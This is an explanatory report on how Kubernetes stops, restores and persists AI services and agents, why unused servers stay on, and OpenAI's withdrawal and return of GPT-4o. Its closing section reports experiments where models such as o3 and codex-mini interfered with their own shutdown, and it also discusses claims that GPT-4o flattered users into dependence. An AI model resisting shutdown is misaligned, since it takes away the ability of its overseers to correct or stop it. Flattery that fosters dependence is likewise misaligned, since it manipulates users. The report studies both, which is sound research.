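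Kubernetes stops a Pod in stages. The API server first records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away. When the kubelet on the Pod's node detects the change, it runs a preparatory command if the operator has defined one. Each container's main process then receives a TERM signal, which is a request to exit. The chatbot has until the deadline to finish its replies and save its logs. If any process is still running at the deadline, the node sends it a KILL signal, which it can't catch or ignore. The kubelet then has the API server remove the Pod's record.

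If a preparatory command is still running when the 30 seconds end, it gets a single extension of two seconds. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full period starts again. The person who writes the Pod's spec can set a much longer period, and the person who deletes the Pod can override it with a shorter one. The program doesn't control whether it stops in any of these cases.

### Records stuck in "Terminating"

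Some objects need cleaning up before their records disappear. For example, deleting the record of a rented storage disk shouldn't leave the company paying for a disk that its cluster no longer lists. To prevent this, a record can carry finalizers, which are markers that each name a clean-up step. The API server keeps the record until all of its finalizers have been removed.

Kubernetes' *Finalizers* describes what happens when someone asks to delete an object that has a finalizer. The API server writes the time of the request into the object and returns "Accepted". The object is now terminating. The controller responsible for the finalizer detects the change, cleans up and removes the finalizer. Once the last finalizer is gone, Kubernetes deletes the object. After the request, nobody can cancel the deletion or add new finalizers to prolong it.

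A finalizer usually contains only a name, with no instructions, so if no running controller recognises the name, the clean-up never happens and the finalizer stays. The Kubernetes post from 2021 demonstrates this fault by putting a finalizer called "kubernetes", which normally belongs on another kind of object, on an empty settings record and then deleting the record. The command prints that the record has been deleted, but keeps running in the background and never finishes. Kubernetes has only updated the record, adding the time of the deletion request. The record disappears when the operator removes the finalizer by hand.

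This can happen to an AI service when someone mistakenly removes its parts in the wrong order. Suppose the company manages its chatbots with its own controller, which puts a finalizer on each chatbot's record so that it can release the chatbot's reserved graphics processors before the record is deleted. If an engineer uninstalls the controller and then deletes the records, the controller is no longer there to clear the finalizers, and the records stay in "Terminating" indefinitely.

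Whether a chatbot is still running depends on which record is stuck. If the finalizer is on a Pod, the kubelet shuts the Pod down as usual when it detects the deletion request, and only the record remains. If the finalizer is on an owner, the chatbot may well still be running, because under background deletion the garbage collector deletes dependents only after the owner is gone. Until then, the owner's Pods can keep running, and their own controllers can keep repairing them. An operator can't tell from the word "Terminating" alone and has to check for running containers.

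Removing the finalizer by hand completes the deletion but skips the clean-up. In the example, the company's processors might remain reserved with no record of why. The Kubernetes project therefore advises against it unless someone understands the finalizer's purpose and has done the clean-up another way. Forcing the deletion of a stuck namespace, a named group of objects in a cluster, can leave objects behind after the namespace is gone, according to the Kubernetes post. If someone then creates a namespace with the same name, those objects sometimes reappear in it.

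### What a disruption budget blocks

Administrators regularly need to empty a node, for example to update its operating system. They do this with a drain, which stops new Pods from arriving and evicts the ones already there. If an administrator drained two of the chatbot's nodes in quick succession, only one copy would be left to answer users. The chatbot's owner can guard against this with a disruption budget, a record that sets how many copies must stay available. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563*, a proposal for a new way of handling evictions, calls the disruption budget the only standard protection against eviction that application owners have.

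Suppose the budget requires two of the three copies to stay available. The administrator drains node 1, and its Pod begins to shut down. Kubernetes starts a replacement on another node, which needs two minutes to load its model. If the administrator tries to drain node 2 during that time, the drain waits. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* explains that the API server responds to each eviction request by either deleting the Pod or returning the error "Too Many Requests". After that error, the drain tool keeps retrying. In a similar example from Kubernetes, the remaining nodes have no room for the next replacement, so the second drain can't finish until the administrator adds a machine.

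A faulty program can hold up maintenance too. By default, a drain waits for an application's unhealthy Pods to recover, and a chatbot that crashes at every start because of a bug will never recover. The Kubernetes project recommends a setting that lets drains evict unhealthy Pods without waiting.

The budget applies only to requests that go through the eviction route. Deleting a Pod or Deployment directly bypasses it, as does a rolling update, in which a Deployment replaces its Pods with a new version a few at a time. The budget can't prevent hardware failures, though Pods lost that way count towards the number unavailable. According to ahmet.im's *kubernetes evictions*, an engineer's account of how Pods leave nodes, Kubernetes also bypasses the eviction route when it clears Pods from a node that has stopped responding. A disruption budget therefore keeps maintenance tools from removing too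 many copies at once, but does very little to stop someone who wants to remove the chatbot.

### Running on without the controllers

If an operator switches off the controllers to keep the chatbot from returning, the cluster stops creating new Pods, but the existing ones keep running because a running container doesn't need a controller. The kubelets also continue to restart any container that crashes. Stopping the kubelet on a node ends those restarts, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, the containers on that node keep running.

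Switching off the controllers also disables much of the removal process, including the garbage collector, which is itself a controller. If the operator deletes the Deployment after stopping the garbage collector, the API server removes the Deployment's record, but the ReplicaSet and its Pods remain until the collector runs again.

A network fault can produce the same situation by accident. Amazon Web Services' *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* reports that Pods kept running when their nodes lost contact with the control plane. The kubelet learns about deletions from the API server, so a deletion had no effect on a disconnected node until the connection returned.

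The rest of the cluster responded differently depending on how many nodes were missing. When a minority dropped out, the control plane took 40 seconds to declare them unreachable, then waited the usual five minutes before replacing their Pods elsewhere. (Kubernetes' *Node Status* gives 50 seconds for the first wait.) The old Pods appeared as "Terminating" but were still running. When every node was cut off, the control plane cancelled the evictions and left the Pods where they were. It did the same when at least 55% of the nodes in one zone were missing, except in clusters of three nodes or fewer. AWS tested one application in a particular set-up and cautions that other clusters may behave differently.

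If a node restarted while it was disconnected from the API server, its kubelet couldn't retrieve the list of Pods to run, so it started none of them until the connection returned. Static Pods are the exception because the kubelet manages them directly and can restart them without the API server. AWS generally advises against using static Pods for applications.

A missing record doesn't prove that a program has stopped. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* lists three ways for the record of a Pod on an unreachable node to disappear: a person or controller deletes the node's own record, the kubelet reconnects, stops the Pod and removes its record, or a user forces the deletion. Only the kubelet's return confirms that the program has stopped. After a forced deletion, a chatbot still running on the node has no entry in the cluster's list of Pods but may still be answering anyone who can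 reach it. Records can also outlast their programs, since a failed Pod stays on the list until a person or controller removes it.

### Which effects count as resistance

In this report, a cluster "resists" removal when, working as designed, it blocks or reverses the removal of a program and would do so again however often the operator tried. This is more useful than applying the word to every program that is hard to remove, and it doesn't imply that the cluster has a motive.

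Restoration from a surviving record clearly qualifies. If the operator repeatedly deletes the chatbot's Pods, the controller will keep replacing them to maintain three. But the resistance applies only to removals below the highest record. If the operator changes the number in that record from three to zero, the same controller will terminate the Pods, just as it terminated the surplus Pods in the website example. It matches the number in the record, with no bias towards more copies.

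Disruption budgets partly protect Pods from removal. They block evictions while too few copies are healthy, but anyone with permission to delete the Pods directly can bypass them.

The grace period only delays removal. A finalizer also only delays it while its controller is working, but if the controller is gone, the record stays stuck, which is usually a fault. Kubernetes also lets people block deletion deliberately by using a finalizer that no controller handles, and the stuck record then looks exactly the same as it does when there is a fault.

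When a node loses contact with the control plane, a program on it may keep running because the order to stop never arrives. This is a fault rather than a refusal to stop. A chatbot that keeps answering after an operator switches off the controllers isn't resisting either, because switching them off disables repair but doesn't tell the program to stop.

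## What continues when the program is an AI model or agent

When the ReplicaSet controller replaces a deleted Pod, users get the chatbot back. The new Pod runs the same program and answers at the same address, but it has none of the old process's working memory. After an update, it may run a different model. The company keeps the parts of a hosted AI service in different places, and a restart preserves some of them and destroys others.

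### The parts of a hosted AI service

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it replies to a given text. The company stores them as files, inside the chatbot's image or on a separate disk. Answering a user doesn't change these files, so each conversation starts from the same weights.

The serving process loads the weights and computes replies. It also holds in memory the text of the conversation it is working on and a cache of intermediate results, which saves it from reprocessing the whole text for every word. Both disappear from memory when the process ends. The conversation survives only if its text is also stored elsewhere, such as in the user's browser or a database. Any process running the same model can then rebuild the cache from that text.

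An agent, an AI model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps, may keep notes and half-finished files on a persistent disk. The agent needs credentials, such as access keys, to use its tools, and Kubernetes can store these in records called Secrets. Kubernetes can also use a record called a CronJob to start a task at set times, such as a nightly summary of complaints. A record called a Service gives the chatbot a fixed name, and Kubernetes sends requests for that name to whichever Pods have the right label.

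The table shows what happens to each part in four events. It applies to a common arrangement in which the company creates the disk, credentials, schedule and name as separate records that the Deployment doesn't own.

| Part | Restart | Replacement on another node | Version update | Deletion of the Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same files, loaded again | Same files, fetched if the node lacks them | Different files if the new version uses another model | Files stay in storage |
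| Serving process | Ends, and a new one starts | Ends, and a new one starts | Ends, and a new one starts | Ends |
| Conversation or task in progress | Only the part saved elsewhere survives | Only the part saved elsewhere survives | The saved part survives, perhaps for a different model to continue | The saved part survives, with no program to continue it |
| Saved memory | Survives | Survives if the new node can attach the disk | Survives | Survives |
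| Credentials | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Scheduled jobs | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive, and keep starting |
| Public name | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, with no Pods behind it |

An operator who deletes only the Deployment leaves most of the service in place. The access keys still work until someone revokes them. The nightly job still starts on time but fails when it calls the chatbot by name. If a colleague later creates Pods with the label that the Service selects, the name works again and the nightly job succeeds, although nobody meant to restore the chatbot.

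### Interchangeable copies

Kubernetes grew up around programs whose copies can stand in for one another. As Fussell puts it in *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run* (2026), "Nobody cares which copy handled which request." A plain inference server, which only runs a model on the text it receives, fits this pattern well. Let *w* be the weights, *t* the text of the conversation so far and *r* a reply. With the same settings on every copy, the server draws its reply from the distribution

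*P*(*r* | *w*, *t*).

Apart from small numerical differences between machines, it doesn't matter which copy samples the reply. Suppose copy A answers a user's first three messages and then its node fails. The browser sends the fourth message with the whole earlier conversation, and the cluster passes the text to copy B. B has the same *w* and receives the same *t*, so its reply comes from the same distribution as A's would have. The user can't detect the change, and A is no more the chatbot they were talking to than B is.

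A crash in the middle of a reply loses the unfinished text unless the browser kept it. A second attempt will probably read differently, because the server usually picks words partly at random.

An official Kubernetes post (2026) describes the early use of generative AI as stateless calls lasting perhaps 50 milliseconds. In the opinion piece *The Four Pillars of Agentic AI Infrastructure on Kubernetes*, Körbächer (2026) complains that every exchange meant sending a huge chat history across the network again. He wants the infrastructure to hold the memory, in layers that run from fast caches to slower shared stores, so that agents keep their context across restarts. This would reduce network traffic, but a replacement copy could then take over a conversation only if it could reach the stored memory.

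### An agent with its own disk

An agent that works on a task for days typically runs as a single copy with its own files and sits idle most of the time. An operator can approximate this with a one-Pod StatefulSet, a network name and a disk, but the Kubernetes post calls managing this setup for large numbers of agents an "operational nightmare". Agent Sandbox, a project of the Kubernetes special interest group for applications, combines these pieces in a new kind of record called a Sandbox, which describes one Pod with a stable identity and, optionally, persistent storage.

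Agent Sandbox has moved quickly. The release notes for a candidate version 0.5.0 advised against using it in production. The project's *Overview* now uses 1.0.2 as its example version to install and recommends that production users pin the version they run. The record format is still in beta. Google's hosted version, which runs on its managed Kubernetes service GKE, became generally available in May 2026, as Royal and Hockin announced in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (2026).

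According to the API reference for Agent Sandbox, its controller does not replace failed Pods as readily as a Deployment's controllers do. If the Pod as a whole fails, the controller by default leaves it in place and reports the Sandbox as finished. An operator can have the controller replace failed Pods instead, with waits between attempts that start at five seconds and double up to five minutes. If the Pod is deleted, however, the controller creates a new one because the Sandbox's desired mode is still "Running".

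To save money while an agent is idle, an operator can change the mode to "Suspended". The controller then terminates the Pod but keeps the record and the disk. Changing the mode back creates a new Pod and reattaches the disk. The Kubernetes post says agents can "resume exactly where they left off", which is accurate for files on the disk. But the process is new, and anything the agent held only in RAM is lost. Lens' *Storage, health, and revisions*, the documentation of a commercial platform for running agents, advises putting the agent's memory, task state and workspace on the disk and treating everything else as temporary.

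Snapshots can preserve more. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* describes how to save a running sandbox's state and resume it later or on another node without losing progress. Fussell reports that Agent Substrate, a newer open-source project from Google, can resume an agent from a snapshot in under 500 milliseconds. Restoring from a snapshot is the main exception to the table's second row, because the restored program continues from the old one's saved state.

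Snapshots could also allow an agent to be duplicated. The Agent Sandbox documentation recommends a policy under which a sandbox can resume only from its own earlier snapshots. It notes that the platform itself does not impose this limit, and that another policy shares one group of snapshots across all sandboxes made from a template. Under that policy, two sandboxes might start from the same saved state, with the same files and conversation, and diverge as soon as they received different messages.

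Even agents of this kind can begin as interchangeable copies. Starting a Pod adds about a second of delay, so Agent Sandbox can keep a pool of sandboxes ready for users to claim. When the operator changes the pool's template, the controller can replace the unclaimed sandboxes. A claimed sandbox may already contain work that exists nowhere else, and according to the Agent Sandbox reference, the controller never replaces it.

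Deleting a Sandbox removes its disk too, unlike deleting the Deployment in the table, because the Sandbox owns the disk and the garbage collector removes them together. KubeOpenCode, a small open-source project for running coding agents, does the same unless the operator has configured the storage to retain its data. The Sandbox's controller also creates a network Service for the agent if the operator asks for one. At a scheduled shutdown, the controller removes the Pod and this Service but by default keeps the record and the disk.

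### Replaying a task after a crash

A restarted agent can't always tell from its disk or a snapshot what it has already done. Fussell gives the example of a refund agent that receives a dispute, looks up the transaction, checks the refund policy and the account's history, calls a fraud service and asks the customer for more information. Suppose the customer replies three days later, the agent refunds £40, and its node fails just after. If the agent hadn't yet recorded the payment, its replacement finds an open dispute with every check complete and may well pay again. Restoring a snapshot taken just before the payment carries the same risk, because the snapshot has no record of the payment.

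A restarted Kubernetes controller can count the Pods again, but the cluster's state doesn't show whether an AI agent has already sent a refund, so recovering the agent's task requires a history of what it has done.

With a workflow engine, the developer writes a task as a series of steps, and the engine saves each step's result to a database. After a crash, the engine runs the task's code again from the beginning. When it reaches a step that has a saved result, it returns that result without repeating the step. The code therefore runs quickly through the finished part of the task and continues from the first unfinished step. Engineers call this replay, and they call the general approach durable execution.

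If the node had failed just before the payment, the replay would go like this:

| Step | Saved result | During replay |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the transaction | £40 purchase | The engine returns the saved result |
| Ask the model whether the refund policy applies | Yes | The engine returns the saved answer without calling the model |
| Ask the customer for a receipt | Receipt | The engine returns the receipt without writing to the customer again |
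| Pay the refund | None | The engine makes the payment |
| Send a confirmation | None | The engine sends it |

The code has to make the same choices on every run, or the saved results won't match the steps. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the call to the model is itself a step with a saved result. After a crash, the program reuses the saved answer, even if a new call would return a different one.

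Replay repeats any step whose result was not saved, even if the step was completed. If the node fails after the bank has paid but before the engine has saved the result, the engine finds no record of the payment and makes it again. The usual solution is to send the same reference number with every attempt, which works only if the bank ignores repeat requests with a number it has already processed.

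CNCF's *General Availability of Dapr Agents Delivers Production Reliability for Enterprise AI* (2026), a press release from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, announced a framework that gives AI agents a durable workflow engine. The press release claims recovery "without data loss" but gives no measurements. Fussell is a maintainer of Dapr, the software the framework is built on, so he has an interest in persuading readers that agents need this kind of engine. But his point about repeated payments applies to any agent that acts on outside systems without a reliable record of its actions.

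### A new model in the same role

A replacement Pod doesn't have to run the same model as the original. If an engineer edits the chatbot's Deployment to specify an image containing a different developer's model, the rolling update replaces every process and all the weights. The Deployment still has the same name and runs three copies, users reach the chatbot at the same address, and the nightly job still runs. The cluster's records show this as an ordinary update to one continuous service.

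The controllers therefore preserve a role, a named position that some program has to fill. The model filling it can change, just as a shop can always have a cashier on duty without keeping the same cashier. Removing a model from the role doesn't destroy the model. The company probably still stores the old weights and may be running them elsewhere under another name.

An agent's disk complicates this, because the new model gets the previous model's files as well as its role. In Lens' system, an agent's memory and working files "outlive the version that wrote them". In Agent Sandbox, a changed image takes effect only when the controller next creates a Pod. An operator could suspend an agent on Friday, change the image and resume it on Monday with a different model reading the first model's notes. The controller doesn't check whether the new model interprets those notes as the first one did.

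With a workflow engine, the model can change partway through a task. According to CNCF, Dapr Agents lets developers switch language model providers without changing their code. One model could approve a refund before a crash, and another could write the letter to the customer afterwards.

Old files can also keep an update from taking effect. If an operator sets a KubeOpenCode agent to use a newer version of a code repository but the agent's disk already contains a copy, KubeOpenCode doesn't update that copy automatically. The agent then works on the old version even though the record specifies the new one.

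The agent on Monday has a different model from Friday's but the same name and memory, so whether it is the same agent depends on which of these one counts. Agent Sandbox's rules give slightly more weight to the disk than to the model, because an operator can't change a Sandbox's list of disks after creating it but can edit the image at any time.

In *Context Kubernetes*, Mouzouni (2026) similarly expects that across whole organisations, models and agent frameworks will come and go while the layer that manages them persists. His evidence is mainly historical analogy. For instance, he says that VMware, which sold software for managing virtual machines, was worth more than any single program for running them. That comparison concerns which software keeps its commercial value, and his own prototype has not run in a real organisation. The update mechanism is better evidence that roles can outlast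 models, though it can't show how often companies will replace one model with another.

### Drexler's bounded services

"Service" is also the central word in an influential account of how advanced AI might develop. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues against assuming that advanced AI will be one powerful agent. He starts from existing AI systems, which perform tasks that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". As developers automate more tasks, including the development of new AI, these services together could eventually cover everything expected of a general AI. Some of them would be agents, such as self-driving cars, but Drexler argues that they would pursue limited tasks with limited goals.

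The chatbot's Deployment has no such limit, because it specifies three copies but no end date. A Sandbox can have a shutdown time, but the field is optional, and according to Agent Sandbox, a Sandbox without one "never expires". Limits on processors and memory restrict how much a program can use at once, but not how long it can run. A Pod that can use at most *c* processors for a time *T* can use up to *cT* of processor time in total, which has no maximum if *T* has none.

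This is consistent with Drexler, because he and the engineers use "service" for different things. He means a piece of work, while they mean a program that stays available to accept work. One of his examples involves both. He imagines a translation system with superhuman knowledge that turns one string of characters into another, and that people use "again and again and again". Each translation ends, even if the server runs for ten years. If the server is stateless, as in the formula above, one translation leaves nothing behind that could affect the next.

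A company can perform bounded tasks on a server that has no end date, so an indefinitely running server is not evidence that the model has unbounded goals. But a service will stop when its work is done only if someone arranges that, for example by running the task as a Job or setting a shutdown time.

Agents with memory are harder to fit into Drexler's picture. If an agent carries notes from one task to the next, earlier tasks can influence later ones, and it becomes less clear where each task ends. The Kubernetes post describes a move towards agents that "run constantly". In a press release, CNCF (2026) quotes its executive director calling AI a "distributed, always-on workload" and cites its own survey, in which 66% of organisations using generative AI relied on Kubernetes for it. That figure measures how widely organisations use the platform, not how many of their agents keep memory between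 tasks or have no end date.

A task isn't unbounded just because it runs for a long time. A refund that takes three weeks, mostly spent waiting for the customer, still has a clear end. An agent with a standing instruction to handle all the company's refunds is a mixed case, since it completes individual refunds under an assignment with no set end.

Körbächer proposes a kind of record that would be closer to Drexler's description. Besides an image and a network port, it would define a goal, a budget and the tools the agent may use. He doesn't explain how the cluster would enforce the budget. If the cluster did enforce it, an agent could stop when its money ran out, even if everyone had forgotten it was running.

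## Why unused or unwanted services stay switched on

The controllers will keep three copies of the chatbot running as long as the file in Git specifies them, but no controller protects the file. Anyone with the right permission can delete it in a minute, and the controllers will not bring the chatbot back. If the file is still there after several years, people may have forgotten about the chatbot, or they may depend on it too much to remove it.

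### Servers that nobody uses

Companies leave many servers running that do no useful work. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, found that 30% of nearly 4,000 physical servers in North American data centres were comatose, meaning that they had delivered no information or computing services for six months or more. They excluded servers that were still waiting to enter service. From this share, they estimated that 3.6 million servers were comatose in the United States and 10 million worldwide, but they called the finding preliminary, and the world figure is 30% of another firm's estimate of all servers.

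Two years later, Koomey and Taylor published a follow-up, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (2017). Koomey reports in *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week* that by then the data covered more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines.

| Group | Share comatose |
|---|---|
| Physical servers at five facilities, 2014 | About 30% |
| Physical servers at seven other facilities, 2015 | 23% |
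| Both groups combined | 25% |
| Virtual machines, 2015 | About 30% |
| Physical servers at four of the first five facilities, 2014 and then 2015 | 34%, then 8% |

The figure for virtual machines is the most relevant one for a service on Kubernetes. An operator can delete a virtual machine with a command, while retiring a physical server means unplugging it and carrying it away. Yet the share of comatose machines was no lower among virtual machines than among physical servers, so the physical work of removal can't be the main obstacle.

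In the last row, the comatose share at four facilities fell by three quarters in a year after software showed managers how many of their servers were idle. There was no comparison group, and some of the facilities also added servers, which by itself lowers the share. Still, the fall is large, and it fits Koomey and Taylor's view that the causes of comatose servers are management practices, information and incentives rather than technology.

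The exact percentages are less reliable. All the data came from customers of TSO Logic, which sells software for finding this kind of waste, and those customers may not be typical. The 2017 paper also counts 5,760 fifteen-minute intervals in its six months of data, but that many intervals add up to only 60 days, so either the count or the period is wrong. If TSO Logic watched for only 60 days, some of the "comatose" servers may have had work to do once a quarter. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, put the share at 20% to 30%, according to CIO's *1 in 3 data center servers is a zombie*. A fifth to a third seems a fair estimate for company data centres of that time, but it may not hold for clusters that run AI services today.

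Self-healing could keep forgotten services running longer. A program on a forgotten server stops when the server eventually breaks. If the program runs in a Deployment, the controllers replace its Pods on another node, so it keeps running after the machine fails.

A forgotten chatbot would also be hard to find using Koomey and Taylor's 2017 definition, because a machine with any network, user, memory or processor activity doesn't count as comatose. The chatbot holds its weights in memory and responds to the kubelet's health checks day and night, so it may well look active. In 2015, Koomey and Taylor advised operators to look at user access as well. That can also mislead, because if the nightly job still calls the chatbot for a summary of complaints, the chatbot has a regular caller even though nobody may have read a summary for a year.

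### Why the safe choice is to leave it on

According to *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, from the environmental group NRDC, abandoned servers keep running because nobody has noticed they are idle or nobody is willing to risk shutting them down. Better information would show which servers are idle, but people might still be unwilling to take that risk.

Suppose an engineer finds a chatbot that seems to have no users. Let *c* be its monthly cost, *T* the number of months it would otherwise keep running, *p* the probability that something important depends on it, and *L* the loss if that thing breaks. Removing the chatbot is worthwhile when

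*cT* > *pL*.

If the chatbot costs £400 a month and would run for another two years, removing it saves £9,600. If removing it has a 2% chance of causing a £100,000 failure, the expected loss is £2,000, which is less than the saving, so the company should remove it.

The engineer herself gains almost nothing from deleting the chatbot, because the £9,600 goes back to a shared computing budget. But if a payment system turns out to rely on the chatbot, she will have to explain why she deleted it. Even a tiny *p* is therefore a reason for her to leave it alone. Finding out the true value of *p* takes work, and it gets harder as the people who set up the chatbot leave the company.

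She can reduce *L* by setting the number of copies to zero in the Git file and keeping the rest of the file. If someone complains, she can restore the chatbot in a few minutes.

The cost of leaving one unused server on is easy to overlook. Koomey and Taylor mention a 2012 contest in which participants identified about 20,000 comatose servers. Shutting them off saved about 5 megawatts of computing load and another 4 megawatts of cooling and other overheads, or 450 watts per server in total. A forgotten server is also a security risk, because nobody is likely to install its security updates, which gives attackers a way into the data centre. That risk also falls on the company rather than on the person deciding whether to switch the server off.

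### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Dependence works differently, because the owner knows the service is running and may want to shut it down. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had talked to by default. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that users got no notice period. Their old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 model.

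A cluster would handle the replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 as an ordinary update, since the new model fills the same role. But many users cared about GPT-4o itself. Some relied on it for creative writing and found that GPT-5 disrupted their work. Others were attached to it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, from a user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

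Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 8 August to bring the model back. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o went offline. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relays a report in Wired. The posts came mostly from people who felt strongly enough to write, so these percentages don't show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

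OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o, because only paying users had regained access to it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure is a share of paying users or of all users. If it is a share of all users, it could still represent several hundred thousand people, since Willison reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

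The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months, and OpenAI used the time to make the model's replacements more acceptable. The company also became more cautious and gave users more notice before removing later models. GPT-4o's users had 15 days in 2026, but in May of that year OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave GPT-4.5 users 30 days and o3 users 90 days.

### A retirement in stages

GPT-4o remained available after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's menu. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still call it from their programs through OpenAI's API. OpenAI scheduled the earliest API version for shutdown on 23 October 2026. In November 2026, it listed two later versions for shutdown on 14 January 2027, more than seventeen months after the first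 removal from ChatGPT. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

Developers also depend on AI services, less emotionally but in equally practical ways. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and in February 2026 a customer on its support forum asked for a quick answer "before my prod goes down", meaning the live system that the customer's own users relied on (Microsoft, 2026). A reply explained that Microsoft would retire GPT-4o on 31 March, a different date from ChatGPT's.

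OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster removal. However, it lists only three months' notice for GPT-4o's last versions. During the notice period, the company deliberately keeps running a model it no longer wants so that other people's programs don't break. Without the safety exception, the promise would also require it to keep a dangerous model in service.

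### Can a model cause the dependence?

GPT-4o's users may have grown attached to it partly because of how OpenAI trained it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports this argument from a critic named Terre, who held that training on human feedback had made the model prone to flattery and to mirroring users' emotions. He saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of the problem, since the model had led people to resist its retirement.

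The premise has some support. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, four days after releasing it, because the replies were too agreeable. But the campaign alone can't settle the question, because people also protest when a company discontinues a product that was simply good. In November 2026 a developer on OpenAI's forum asked the company not to retire two speech models, saying that "familiar voices matter". Those models only read text aloud, so flattery can't explain the developer's attachment to them.

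Even if Terre is right about the cause, his argument doesn't require GPT-4o to have aimed at staying in service, because people will defend a model they like whether or not it does anything to recruit them.

### Keeping the weights without the service

By October 2026 some of GPT-4o's supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes a proposal by a supporter called BlueBeba to release them under a suitable licence. He didn't ask for the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe. Under this proposal, OpenAI would no longer have to run the model for anyone.

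The proposal distinguishes between losing a retired model's weights and losing the ability to talk to the model. If the company stores the weights privately, it can start the model again, but users can't talk to the model while it isn't running. Private storage alone therefore wouldn't help someone who misses the conversations.

Publishing the weights would let anyone with enough hardware run GPT-4o. If a serious fault were found later, OpenAI could shut down its own copies, but stopping the model entirely would require everyone else running it to shut down theirs.

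### Persistence without a motive

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe this kind of persistence in general terms in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which examines how AI might contribute to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They suggest assessing five properties of AI systems that act largely on their own. One is persistence, meaning how long and how continuously an AI-driven process goes on. Memory, scheduled jobs and continuing services can all prolong a process, and so can an institution's dependence, even when no single copy of the model runs all the time. "None of this requires a desire for self-preservation," they write, because persistence can come from "ordinary design and organizational choices".

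The paper is a conceptual analysis without measurements, so it can't show how many AI services persist this way or how much harm results. Still, one clear example is enough to prove its claim that persistence needs no motive, and a comatose server is one. A server often stays on for years because nobody made any choice about it, so "choices" is perhaps too strong a word for neglect.

Their account of dependence is more developed. An organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do, because it has no workable alternative. They suggest keeping independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for switching to them. GPT-4o fits this in part, since OpenAI removed it permanently only once it judged the replacements ready. But the company always had other models to offer, and the main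 consequence of removal was unhappy customers. A hospital that had handed its scheduling to an AI service and let go of the staff who used to do it would be in a much harder position, and the GPT-4o case is weak evidence about how that would turn out.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging how dangerous a process is by how long it runs. A tightly restricted process can run for years without harm, and one brief action can have lasting effects.

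All of this comes from human choice or forgetfulness, not from a property of AI, and that determines who is responsible. OpenAI's users could protest, but OpenAI made the decisions to restore GPT-4o in August and remove it in February, and the model had no part in either. People also have the power to remove a neglected service, but it may be nobody's job to do so. If the engineer who wrote the chatbot's file has left and no one has taken over, several colleagues may have permission to delete the file while none feels entitled to decide. The company is still answerable for what the chatbot tells people in the meantime.

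## Evidence that AI models interfere with their own shutdown

In some experiments, AI models have interfered with a step that was about to switch them off, whereas the chatbot, the comatose servers and GPT-4o stayed on without doing anything to cause it. Such interference is usually called *shutdown resistance*, whatever its cause. The best-known results date from 2025, and researchers still disagree about why the models interfered.

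### Palisade's maths test

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down, so a model that complied would leave the work unfinished. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown step in 79 of 100 runs.

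Nobody had told o3 to accept the shutdown in those runs. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that o3's interference fell to 7 in 100 runs when Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs with the instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they had it, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without it.

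Some readers objected that the models had received conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues therefore tried four wordings that put the shutdown first. Interference became less common but didn't stop. Another OpenAI model, codex-mini, interfered in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown even with the task incomplete.

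Palisade also moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, so compliance should have improved. Instead, the models interfered with shutdown more often, and Palisade had no explanation.

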